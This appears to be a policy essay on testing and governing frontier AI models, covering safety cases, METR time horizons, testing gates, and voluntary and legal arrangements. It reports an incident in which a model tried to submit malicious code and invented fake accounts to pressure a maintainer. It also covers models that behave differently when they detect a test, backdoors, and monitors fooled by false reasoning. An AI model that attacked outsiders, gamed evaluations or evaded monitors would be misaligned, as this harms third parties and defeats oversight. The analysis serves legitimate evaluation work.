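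In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The attack failed and did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

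AISI's researchers then tried to find out why it had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave the model a summary of its own work and restarted it from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. This time they simulated the internet so nothing could get out. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise.

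After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue working, it attacked in all 25 runs with 16 additions. It still attacked in three of 25 runs when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack. A model's answers to direct questions are therefore poor evidence of how it will behave while carrying out a task.

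The researchers also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios, each with a similar temptation to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
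| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

By the 3/*n* rule, zero attacks in 500 runs would put GPT-5.5's failure rate below 0.6%. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to make the attack work. A more capable model might have succeeded, and OpenAI's two later models did attack in some runs. The lack of attacks may therefore reflect GPT-5.5's limited skill more than good behavior.

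Claude Opus 5.5's result of zero failures looks better, because the model usually rejected the attack as harmful or outside its task. Its 300 runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times. Zero failures would put the failure rate below 1% if all the runs were independent, but only below about 3% if the repeats added nothing new.

Evaluation awareness weakens the result further. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models suspected one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *q* of runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining *n*(1 − *q*) runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is about

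3 / (*n* × (1 − *q*)).

With 300 independent clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% if the model never suspects a test and 10% if it suspects one 90% of the time. If it always suspects one, the runs set no limit, however many there are. Testers also cannot determine how often the model suspects a test from its written reasoning if it sometimes recognizes one without writing that it has.

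Models can also behave worse in a test than they would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might not have attacked if it had thought the victims were real. Still, the researchers recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 believed this when real people were involved, and OpenAI found its models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

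If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, testers may be able to change its internal activity so that it stops treating the test as one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes researchers doing this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. After the change, the model behaved in the test as it did with real users. The researchers could check this result because they had trained the difference in themselves. Testers of an ordinary commercial model would need access to its internal workings and wouldn't have a known answer to check their result against.

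### Planting the danger to test the detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for U.S. intelligence agencies, used the same idea on a larger scale. In 2019 it started the TrojAI program to look for backdoors in AI models. A backdoor, or "trojan", is a hidden behavior that somebody has built into a model. It doesn't show up in ordinary tests, but a particular trigger activates it. For example, an attacker who could tamper with the training data of a system that detects network intruders might teach it to ignore any traffic carrying a secret pattern.

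"This model has no backdoor" is a safety claim that ordinary testing can hardly support. If the trigger is a particular string of 20 letters, a tester would have about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings to try. TrojAI's contractors therefore built tools that inspect a finished model directly. The tools start from the finished model because organizations often use models from outside suppliers without seeing the training data.

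The program's test teams came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories. They planted triggers in models and scored the contractors' tools on models they had withheld. NIST also ran a public leaderboard. The testers knew what they had planted, so they could count what each tool missed, as in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

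*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors in a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have similar models to compare, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backward to reconstruct the input that would set off the backdoor. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

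The remaining limits are serious for anyone inspecting a frontier model. Tools that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams considerable work. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

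The program also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut too. Detecting planted trojans is therefore useful practice for finding natural ones, though a tool's score on planted trojans may not predict how well it detects natural ones.

IARPA's way of scoring detectors may be worth more to AI testers than the detectors themselves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a tool finds 80% of planted backdoors with no false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to

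(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

Without the 80% figure, nobody could do this calculation, and a search that found nothing could mean almost anything. Researchers have begun to do the same for evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that produces a marker when it recognizes a test but rarely mentions that it is being tested, which lets researchers check whether their detection methods work.

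### What testers can verify now

Testers can verify that a stated safeguard exists. If a company says a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, testers can send such requests and check the company's records to see whether the filter blocked them. They can also check that customers get the same filter they tested. These are ordinary facts about a system, like whether a missile has the safety switch its contract specifies.

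They can also measure how long a safeguard resists a defined attack. Safe makers already sell their products this way. A common American rating means that a safe's door withstood 30 minutes of work by experts with specified tools, not that it will never open. A similar claim for an AI model might be that five experienced attackers, each with 100 hours and $20,000 of computing, found no method that worked on most of 50 harmful requests. This is a performance claim about the safeguard, so the company gains by overstating it, and skeptical testers can treat it like any other performance claim.

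A safety claim has to state which attack the safeguard was tested against, because a safeguard may stop one kind of attack but not another. In October 2026, UK AISI examined one safeguard for biological models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found it effective, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains the model further. Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further, so "effective" would mislead a reader who did not know which attack the testers had tried.

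The zero-failure formula also works with hours in place of trials. If attackers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, as in the outside attacks on Fable 5, testers can be 95% confident that attackers of that kind need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. But 100 such attackers working eight hours each would put in 800 hours in a single day. The estimate assumes that attackers succeed at a constant rate, although in practice they learn and share what they find. Such a rating should therefore give the number of hours and let readers judge how many attackers the model will face.

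### Safety cases

When testers cannot check a claim directly, the proposed answer is a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends such arguments, which it calls "assurance cases", together with adversarial testing. One reason is that nobody knows how software with hidden workings will perform in untested scenarios. The guidebook covers military systems that act in the physical world, not commercial chatbots, but the problem is similar.

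Suppose a company claims that an AI agent working on its own computers will get away with a harmful action in fewer than one task in 2,000. Testing this directly would take about 6,000 clean trials. A safety case could split it into three parts:

- The agent attempts a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks. About 300 clean trials would support this.
- A monitor misses fewer than 1 in 20 attempts. Testers could stage about 60 attempts and check that the monitor catches them all.
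- Staff stop every action that the monitor flags. The company could show this with surprise drills.

About 360 trials are enough to estimate the first two rates, which multiply to 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000. Confidence in both estimates together is slightly lower than in each alone, at about 90%, because either could be wrong. Weapons testers similarly save effort by using earlier evidence. In DOT&E's example, this cuts a test from 7,780 miles to 2,940. But DOT&E warns against simply pooling results from different tests, because the conditions may have differed.

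The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the agent's own attempts as often as the staged ones. It may not, because Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the false reasoning made the attack look legitimate. If the monitor missed 60% of such attempts instead of 5%, the agent would get away with a harmful action in about one task in 167, 12 times the rate the company had claimed. Testers should therefore include real attempts by models among the staged ones, and they can use some from AISI's July test.

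A safety case can also omit a danger that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, a safety case for a cybersecurity test might have covered stolen data and escaped code but not an agent that invents people to pressure a stranger. Since the company usually writes the argument, outside reviewers should look for flaws in it, as DARPA's testers do with designs for quantum computers. If there is no evidence for a step in the argument, such as the claim that a large language model has no backdoors, the company needs another safeguard that will work even if that step is false.

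## Fixed stages and fast-changing AI models

A safety case describes one version of a model, and the company may replace that version before outsiders finish reviewing it. DARPA can take 18 months over QBI's first two stages because a company with a design for a 2033 machine will probably still be working on much the same machine when they end, while an AI company may have released several stronger models by then.

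### How METR measures the pace

The best-known measure of this pace is METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has roughly this form:

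chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An agent's 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success is about even across such tasks overall, but varies from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

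The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth over QBI's first two stages would be

2^(18/3.6) = 2⁵ = 32.

If the trend holds, a company whose best model can do one-hour tasks at the start of an 18-month review would finish the review with a model that can do 32-hour tasks, about four days of a person's work. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days over the long run. At those rates, task length would grow 18-fold or sevenfold during the review.

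The tests also go out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At the November rate, horizons would grow from one hour to 16 in 14.4 months. A government that fixed its tests at the start of an 18-month review would therefore no longer be able to tell strong models apart before the review ended.

### What the time horizon leaves out

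A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

The time horizon of any one model is also uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

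Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can grade them. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen. Models also do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

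Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived his METR-style figures from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks.

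The time horizon also does not measure safety, since a model with a longer horizon may have better or worse safeguards than its predecessor. The 32-fold figure is a reason to expect old test results to mislead, but it does not measure how much more dangerous the new models are.

### Where to put a gate

QBI's gates control access to DARPA's money, which the largest AI companies do not need. A gate for those companies would have to control something they want to do, such as training, using, selling or changing a model.

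Before a large training run, testers can examine only how much computing power the company plans to use, how its earlier models behaved and how well it protects its computers from thieves. Stopping a model at this stage prevents the most harm, because it cannot have harmed anyone yet. But testers would have to guess what the model will be able to do, and they could easily block a harmless one. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, dealt with this by requiring tests during training, each time the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold. Brundage and colleagues also include training runs among the events that should trigger an audit.

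Harm can begin before training ends, because companies train agents by letting them practice tasks with real tools. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks in 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. It has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

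At a gate before the company uses the model internally, testers have much better evidence because they can run the model. By then, though, a thief could have stolen it, or it could have attacked outside computers during a test. The company will also be eager to start using it for research. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused most of the gain but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). If METR is right, a company that faces no gate until public release could use an untested model to build the next one. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for such reasons, and Anthropic's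 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

Most outside testing now happens at the public release stage, when testers can examine nearly the same product that customers will get, including its filters. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it often cheated on tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). By this stage, any harm from months of internal use has already happened. If the company lets people download the model, this is also the last effective gate, because nobody can recall the copies.

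After a major update, testers have records of real use and incidents that they don't have at any earlier gate, but by then the harm may already have reached customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that further training and new releases trigger a review, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require one.

Any threshold needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose a rule requires a full review when an update raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 5 percentage points. A company could make ten updates that each raise the rate by 3 points, for a total of 30, without ever triggering a review. Testers should therefore compare each update with both the last version they fully tested and the previous update.

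If a government could run only one of these gates for the most capable models, the best choice would probably be the one before internal use, when testers have a real model and few people have access to it. But the safeguards for customers may not be ready by then, so testers would have to come back before release to check them.

### The tested version and the version in use

Customers use a model combined with instructions, tools and filters. To test a model, METR, for example, has to choose the software that lets it use tools and work through a task step by step. The result applies to the model running in that software, and the same model may do better or worse in a customer's software.

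A company can change any of the parts without giving the product a new name. Further training can change what a model knows and which requests it refuses. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it has a web browser and a place to run code. Instructions can also change what a model does. In UK AISI's replays, Claude Mythos 5 attacked far less often when the researchers told it not to. If a model passed a safety test with a similar instruction in place and a customer then deleted that instruction, the result would no longer apply.

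New safeguards can make old results wrong too. If a company adds a filter after testing, the old safety result will probably understate how safe the model now is. The old performance scores may be too high, because the filter will sometimes block legitimate work. A company that advertises its performance score from before the filter alongside its safety result from after it is combining results from two different versions of the product.

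Sometimes the product stays the same but its use changes. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit buildings. Aircrews later learned to hit moving vehicles with it. A human crew can adapt to a new mission, but an autonomous vehicle tested on well-marked American roads might fail in Britain, where it has to drive on the left. Similarly, customers may manage their servers with a model that was tested as a writing assistant.

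### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems warns that testing a system that keeps learning in use gives "only a snapshot". In one example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, so it may then refuse to cross passable brown ground. The change could be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a plowed field.

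A system that keeps learning in use can drift away from the performance its users need. It can also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly everything from its original training. What it learned about rare situations is the most vulnerable. A vehicle that spends two years on quiet roads may lose what it learned about ambushes, and ordinary driving would not reveal the loss.

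The guidebook recommends continuous testing, further testing after the military has accepted the system, and "runtime assurance", which means checking a system as it operates and keeping it within safe limits. It also warns that burdensome or outdated test procedures could deprive soldiers of a system that adapts faster than the enemy. Commercial language models differ somewhat because they usually change when the company releases a new version, so outsiders can at least watch for releases.

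The Pentagon's developmental testing office goes further on its web page about AI, where it calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and wants testing to continue after fielding. The claim about fixed configurations seems too strong for frontier AI. A company can keep an exact copy of the tested version, and testers need that copy to find out whether an update made the model worse.

A Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons, quoted in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, describes when a changed weapon needs new approval. An earlier approval does not cover a variant whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials reviewed. Such a variant needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding. A similar rule for frontier AI could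 list changes in training, tools, customers and known methods of attack. The Pentagon's rule does not define how much difference is too much, so someone still has to decide whether a given change requires new review.

The guidance is ahead of what the Pentagon can do. The Pentagon has had a manual for operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, since December 2024, but its developmental testing office offers only guidance for now while it works on a formal policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs constant updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* points out that there is also no consensus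 on how often to retest a system in use.

### Results that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a condition changed materially, the auditors would flag or downgrade the result until someone had reviewed it. Similarly, aviation authorities already require a certified organization to apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

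They would match the frequency of checks to how quickly things change:

| What can change | How auditors check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Management, safety culture, security | Detailed review | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, further training, incidents | Review of that event | Each time one happens |
| The model's answers, its settings, how people use it | Automated monitoring | Continuously |

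A result should also have an expiry date, because attackers learn new methods even if the company changes nothing. For a whole line of models, testers could choose the date by how close the company is to a dangerous level of ability:

months until the next full test = 3.6 × log₂(dangerous horizon / current horizon).

Suppose experts decide that a company needs stronger safeguards once its models have a 32-hour horizon, and its best model has an 8-hour horizon. The company is two doublings, or 7.2 months, from the 32-hour threshold. If the model's true horizon is 2.3 times the estimate, the company will reach 32 hours more than four months sooner, so a careful tester would return within three months. The formula works only for dangers that grow with the length of the software tasks models can complete. Testers would need a different measure for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

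Automated monitoring can be cheap. Suppose testers spend $10 a day to send a model 1,000 harmful requests through an ordinary customer account, and it normally answers about ten of them. Random variation would rarely push that number above 20, so if the model answers 30 one morning, something has changed. But the monitoring covers only the kinds of request the testers send, and a model that can distinguish the test requests from real ones may refuse them while answering real attackers.

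Testers who work inside the company can learn of a change before it reaches customers. They could read the plan for an update, ask the engineers what it is for and decide whether it needs a full review. This kind of access helped the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring find that nobody was monitoring some of the training runs, which outsiders using the public product could not have discovered. As in QBI, such testers could grow too friendly with the engineers.

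### Testing without slowing the company

Altepeter promised in 2025 that QBI would do its evaluations "without slowing the companies down". DARPA can make this promise because a quantum computer takes years to build. Its testers can measure one component while engineers design the next, and the government pays for the testing and part of the company's work. A company that fails a stage loses only DARPA's support and may go on building. If the testers discover a fatal flaw six months late, DARPA has wasted some money, but no dangerous machine has reached the public.

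AI testers can do much of their work in the same way. METR's time-horizon evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks. In principle the roughly 1,000 runs need only about a day, but METR also has to set up access, choose suitable software, repair broken tasks and check for cheating. If testers got an early version of the model during training, they could do most of this preparation before the final version was ready. If preparation took six weeks and the final tests took two, finishing the preparation early would cut the company's wait from eight weeks to two.

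The last two weeks are harder to avoid, because the final round of training can change a model's behavior. A company that releases the model while the tests are still running avoids the delay by exposing its customers to the risk. QBI's promise can therefore apply to the preparation, but a gate can stop a dangerous release only if the company can be made to wait.

Staged testing also requires enough testers. METR says it cannot measure every important model, and at one point in 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. If the law required a two-week test and the only qualified team was busy for two months, the company would wait about ten weeks for the result.

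### Would waiting hand the lead to rivals?

Opponents of mandatory tests argue that any wait helps competitors, especially Chinese companies that American law cannot restrain. Progress is fast enough to make this a serious argument. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks and 77% in 90 days. A model that was ahead when it was finished could be behind by the time it reached customers after a 90-day wait.

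However, a wait before public release harms the company less than these figures suggest, because its researchers can keep working and may already be training the next model while testers examine this one. The company loses two weeks of sales, but if its American rivals face the same test, none of them gains on the others.

Waiting to use a new model internally slows research. Suppose a new model would let a company do 20% more research each day than its current one. With a 60-day wait, the company would lose 12 days of work at its current pace. If its nearest foreign rival is four months behind, that is a tenth of its lead. If it faced the same wait for each of five new models, it would lose half its lead. This is the strongest case for the objection, and it means long waits should apply only to models that are much stronger than anything already tested.

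The Federation of American Scientists' proposal answers that adopting AI too fast can expose weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. An army gains nothing from being the first to use a model for planning if the model is unreliable. This argument is persuasive for a military buyer, which suffers if the model fails. But a company may lose less from a failure than from a late launch, particularly if the failure harms others.

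Predictability matters nearly as much as length. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and came with almost no warning. If Anthropic had known a year earlier that every such model would spend 18 days with testers before launch, it could have planned the launch around that. A rule could make the wait predictable by setting a deadline for the testers as well. If they had not reported by then, the company could release the model unless the government gave a written reason for needing more time. This would put pressure on the government to hire enough testers, but if it didn't, it would be letting untested models through.

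## What makes companies submit to testing

A government can make a company wait for test results only if it controls something the company needs. The U.S. government controls weapons sales because the Pentagon is the main buyer of fighters and missiles, and contractors need the government's permission to sell them abroad. A company whose missile fails therefore can't simply find another customer. The Pentagon has less power once it depends on a weapon that only one company makes, as with the F-35, but contractors still don't refuse testing because they would lose the program.

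Quantum companies join QBI voluntarily, and only because DARPA offers them something in return. Frontier AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so they don't need sales to the Pentagon or money from DARPA. Governments have tried or considered several other ways to get companies to submit to testing, which differ most in what happens to a company that refuses or fails a test.

| Arrangement | If the company refuses | If the company fails |
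|---|---|---|
| Weapons contract | It loses the sale | The Pentagon can delay, cut or cancel the order |
| QBI | It gets no money from DARPA | DARPA stops paying, and the company may go on building |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing under the order itself |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | A fine | Required repairs, removal from the EU market, or a fine |
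| Purchasing rule | It loses that buyer | It loses that buyer |
| Insurance | It pays more or gets no cover | It pays more or gets no cover |
| Amodei's proposed law | It breaks the law | The government can block the model's release, internal use or training |

### What a quantum company gets from DARPA

One applicant to QBI asked what DARPA's testers could offer that would make "a grueling slog" worth it. DARPA answered that it had assembled the best quantum test team in the world, with experts in physics, whole systems and the value of the computations. A startup could hardly hire such a team itself. By being tested, it gets expert criticism while it can still change its design, and an advocate inside the government if the design passes the tests.

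A company also gets money, through "other transaction agreements". Most federal purchasing rules do not cover these contracts, so the two sides can negotiate terms that suit an unfinished technology. For example, a company can add or drop partners between stages. DARPA planned to modify each Stage A agreement into a Stage B agreement, and later into a Stage C agreement. This saves both sides from starting over, but DARPA never has to agree to the next modification.

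DARPA pays a fixed sum for each completed milestone. In weapons development, by contrast, the government often reimburses a contractor's costs, so taxpayers bear much of any overrun. If DARPA agrees to pay $10 million for a completed prototype test and the company spends $16 million on it, the company bears the extra $6 million. If the company never completes the test, it doesn't get the $10 million.

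DARPA also pays for at most a third of the effort in Stage B and half in Stage C. To get the full $10 million available for negotiated work in Stage B, a company would have to run a $30 million effort and find the other $20 million itself. To get the full $300 million in Stage C, it would need a $600 million effort. Each promotion therefore requires some confidence from investors who are risking their own money.

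However, a company could cover its share of the costs with other federal money, and that share would then be weak evidence of what private investors think. When an applicant asked whether a company's share could come from other federal research grants, DARPA said it expected no constraints beyond those in its call for proposals and the negotiated agreement.

### The same offer to an AI company

A startup may depend on QBI's money to build its next prototype, but the money would hardly matter to a leading AI company. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026. DARPA's limit of $300 million, spread over about three years, is less than 0.02% of that.

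Anthropic's federal contracts are small too. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, using the same flexible type of contract as QBI. The company has also shown that it will risk the government's displeasure. It refused to give in to pressure to remove protections on its technology, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A buyer's power makes products safer only if the buyer wants them to be safer, and in that dispute the government was pushing for fewer protections.

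Still, $300 million could pay for a short delay. Suppose a company has annual sales of $50 billion and expects a new model to raise them by 10%. Each day of delay would cost it about $14 million in sales, so $300 million would cover about three weeks. But a payment of that size would not persuade the company to reveal a danger that might keep the model off the market for a year.

The other two benefits of QBI, expert criticism and an advocate, may appeal more to AI companies. According to EY, several leading developers gave CAISI access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements that the administration announced on May 5, 2026. A government that had tested a model and found its safeguards adequate would also be a useful advocate. With such a finding for Fable 5 in June, Anthropic might have kept its customers during the 18 days when it had to shut the model off. Voluntary testing therefore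 works least well for companies that suspect their models are dangerous, because they have the least reason to agree to it.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity relies on voluntary cooperation. It told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had until August 1 to design a framework for working with developers. Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that a developer may ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

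An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. PBS reported that Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry, which still feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory. The final order is meant to prevent this and does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

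The order's supporters can argue that the government knows things about cyberattacks that no company does, such as which flaws foreign spies are using, and cannot share them in a public benchmark. The main benefit of testing is that it gives defenders time. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, trusted partners can start repairing that software before attackers get the model. Companies have a reason to cooperate, since none wants its model used in the next big attack.

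But the classified test only sorts models into covered and uncovered ones. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that the order gives the government no authority to stop a launch, even if the test shows that the model is extremely dangerous. Outsiders also can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, urged Trump to release the framework, which the administration had kept confidential.

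The government already had a stronger power, which it used ten days later when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls can force an AI company to do something that costs it a great deal. But they are a poor consequence for a failed test, because they restrict who may use a model by nationality even when the danger has nothing to do with nationality. Anthropic also had no published standard to meet and could not know in advance what would satisfy the government.

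Under the voluntary framework too, a developer that gives the government early access may be supplying the evidence for a ban. It may still cooperate, because it would lose less from a ban before launch than from one afterwards. It would have more reason to cooperate if officials said in advance which results would lead to controls.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and says the signatories left open the possibility of putting them into law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary.

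The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
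- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can start by studying how a company works, but can't verify that a control meets its specification until somebody has written that specification. Since the standards are internal, each company could write its own, and two companies could both pass even if one allowed risks that the other forbade.

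The best argument for the Accord is its speed. Congress might have taken years to pass a law, while six competitors agreed to outside audits less than three weeks after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown that September. The Accord's dates also let outsiders check whether companies are complying. On January 1, any reporter can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have broken its promise to the President. Existing laws against fraud and deceptive advertising may apply if a company falsely tells its investors or customers that it has passed an audit.

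Those laws punish false statements about the test but not bad results, so a company whose auditor finds a serious flaw can still release the model if it doesn't lie about the finding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer.

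The administration has hinted at harsher treatment. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said that the message was prompted by an incident at Anthropic, in which a model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A threat like this may work, since companies know from June what the government can do. But when officials don't name the penalty, a company can't weigh it against what it would lose by delaying a launch, and officials can punish a company they dislike and spare one they favor.

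### What the European Commission can compel

The European Union has the clearest consequences now in force. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict or recall the model.

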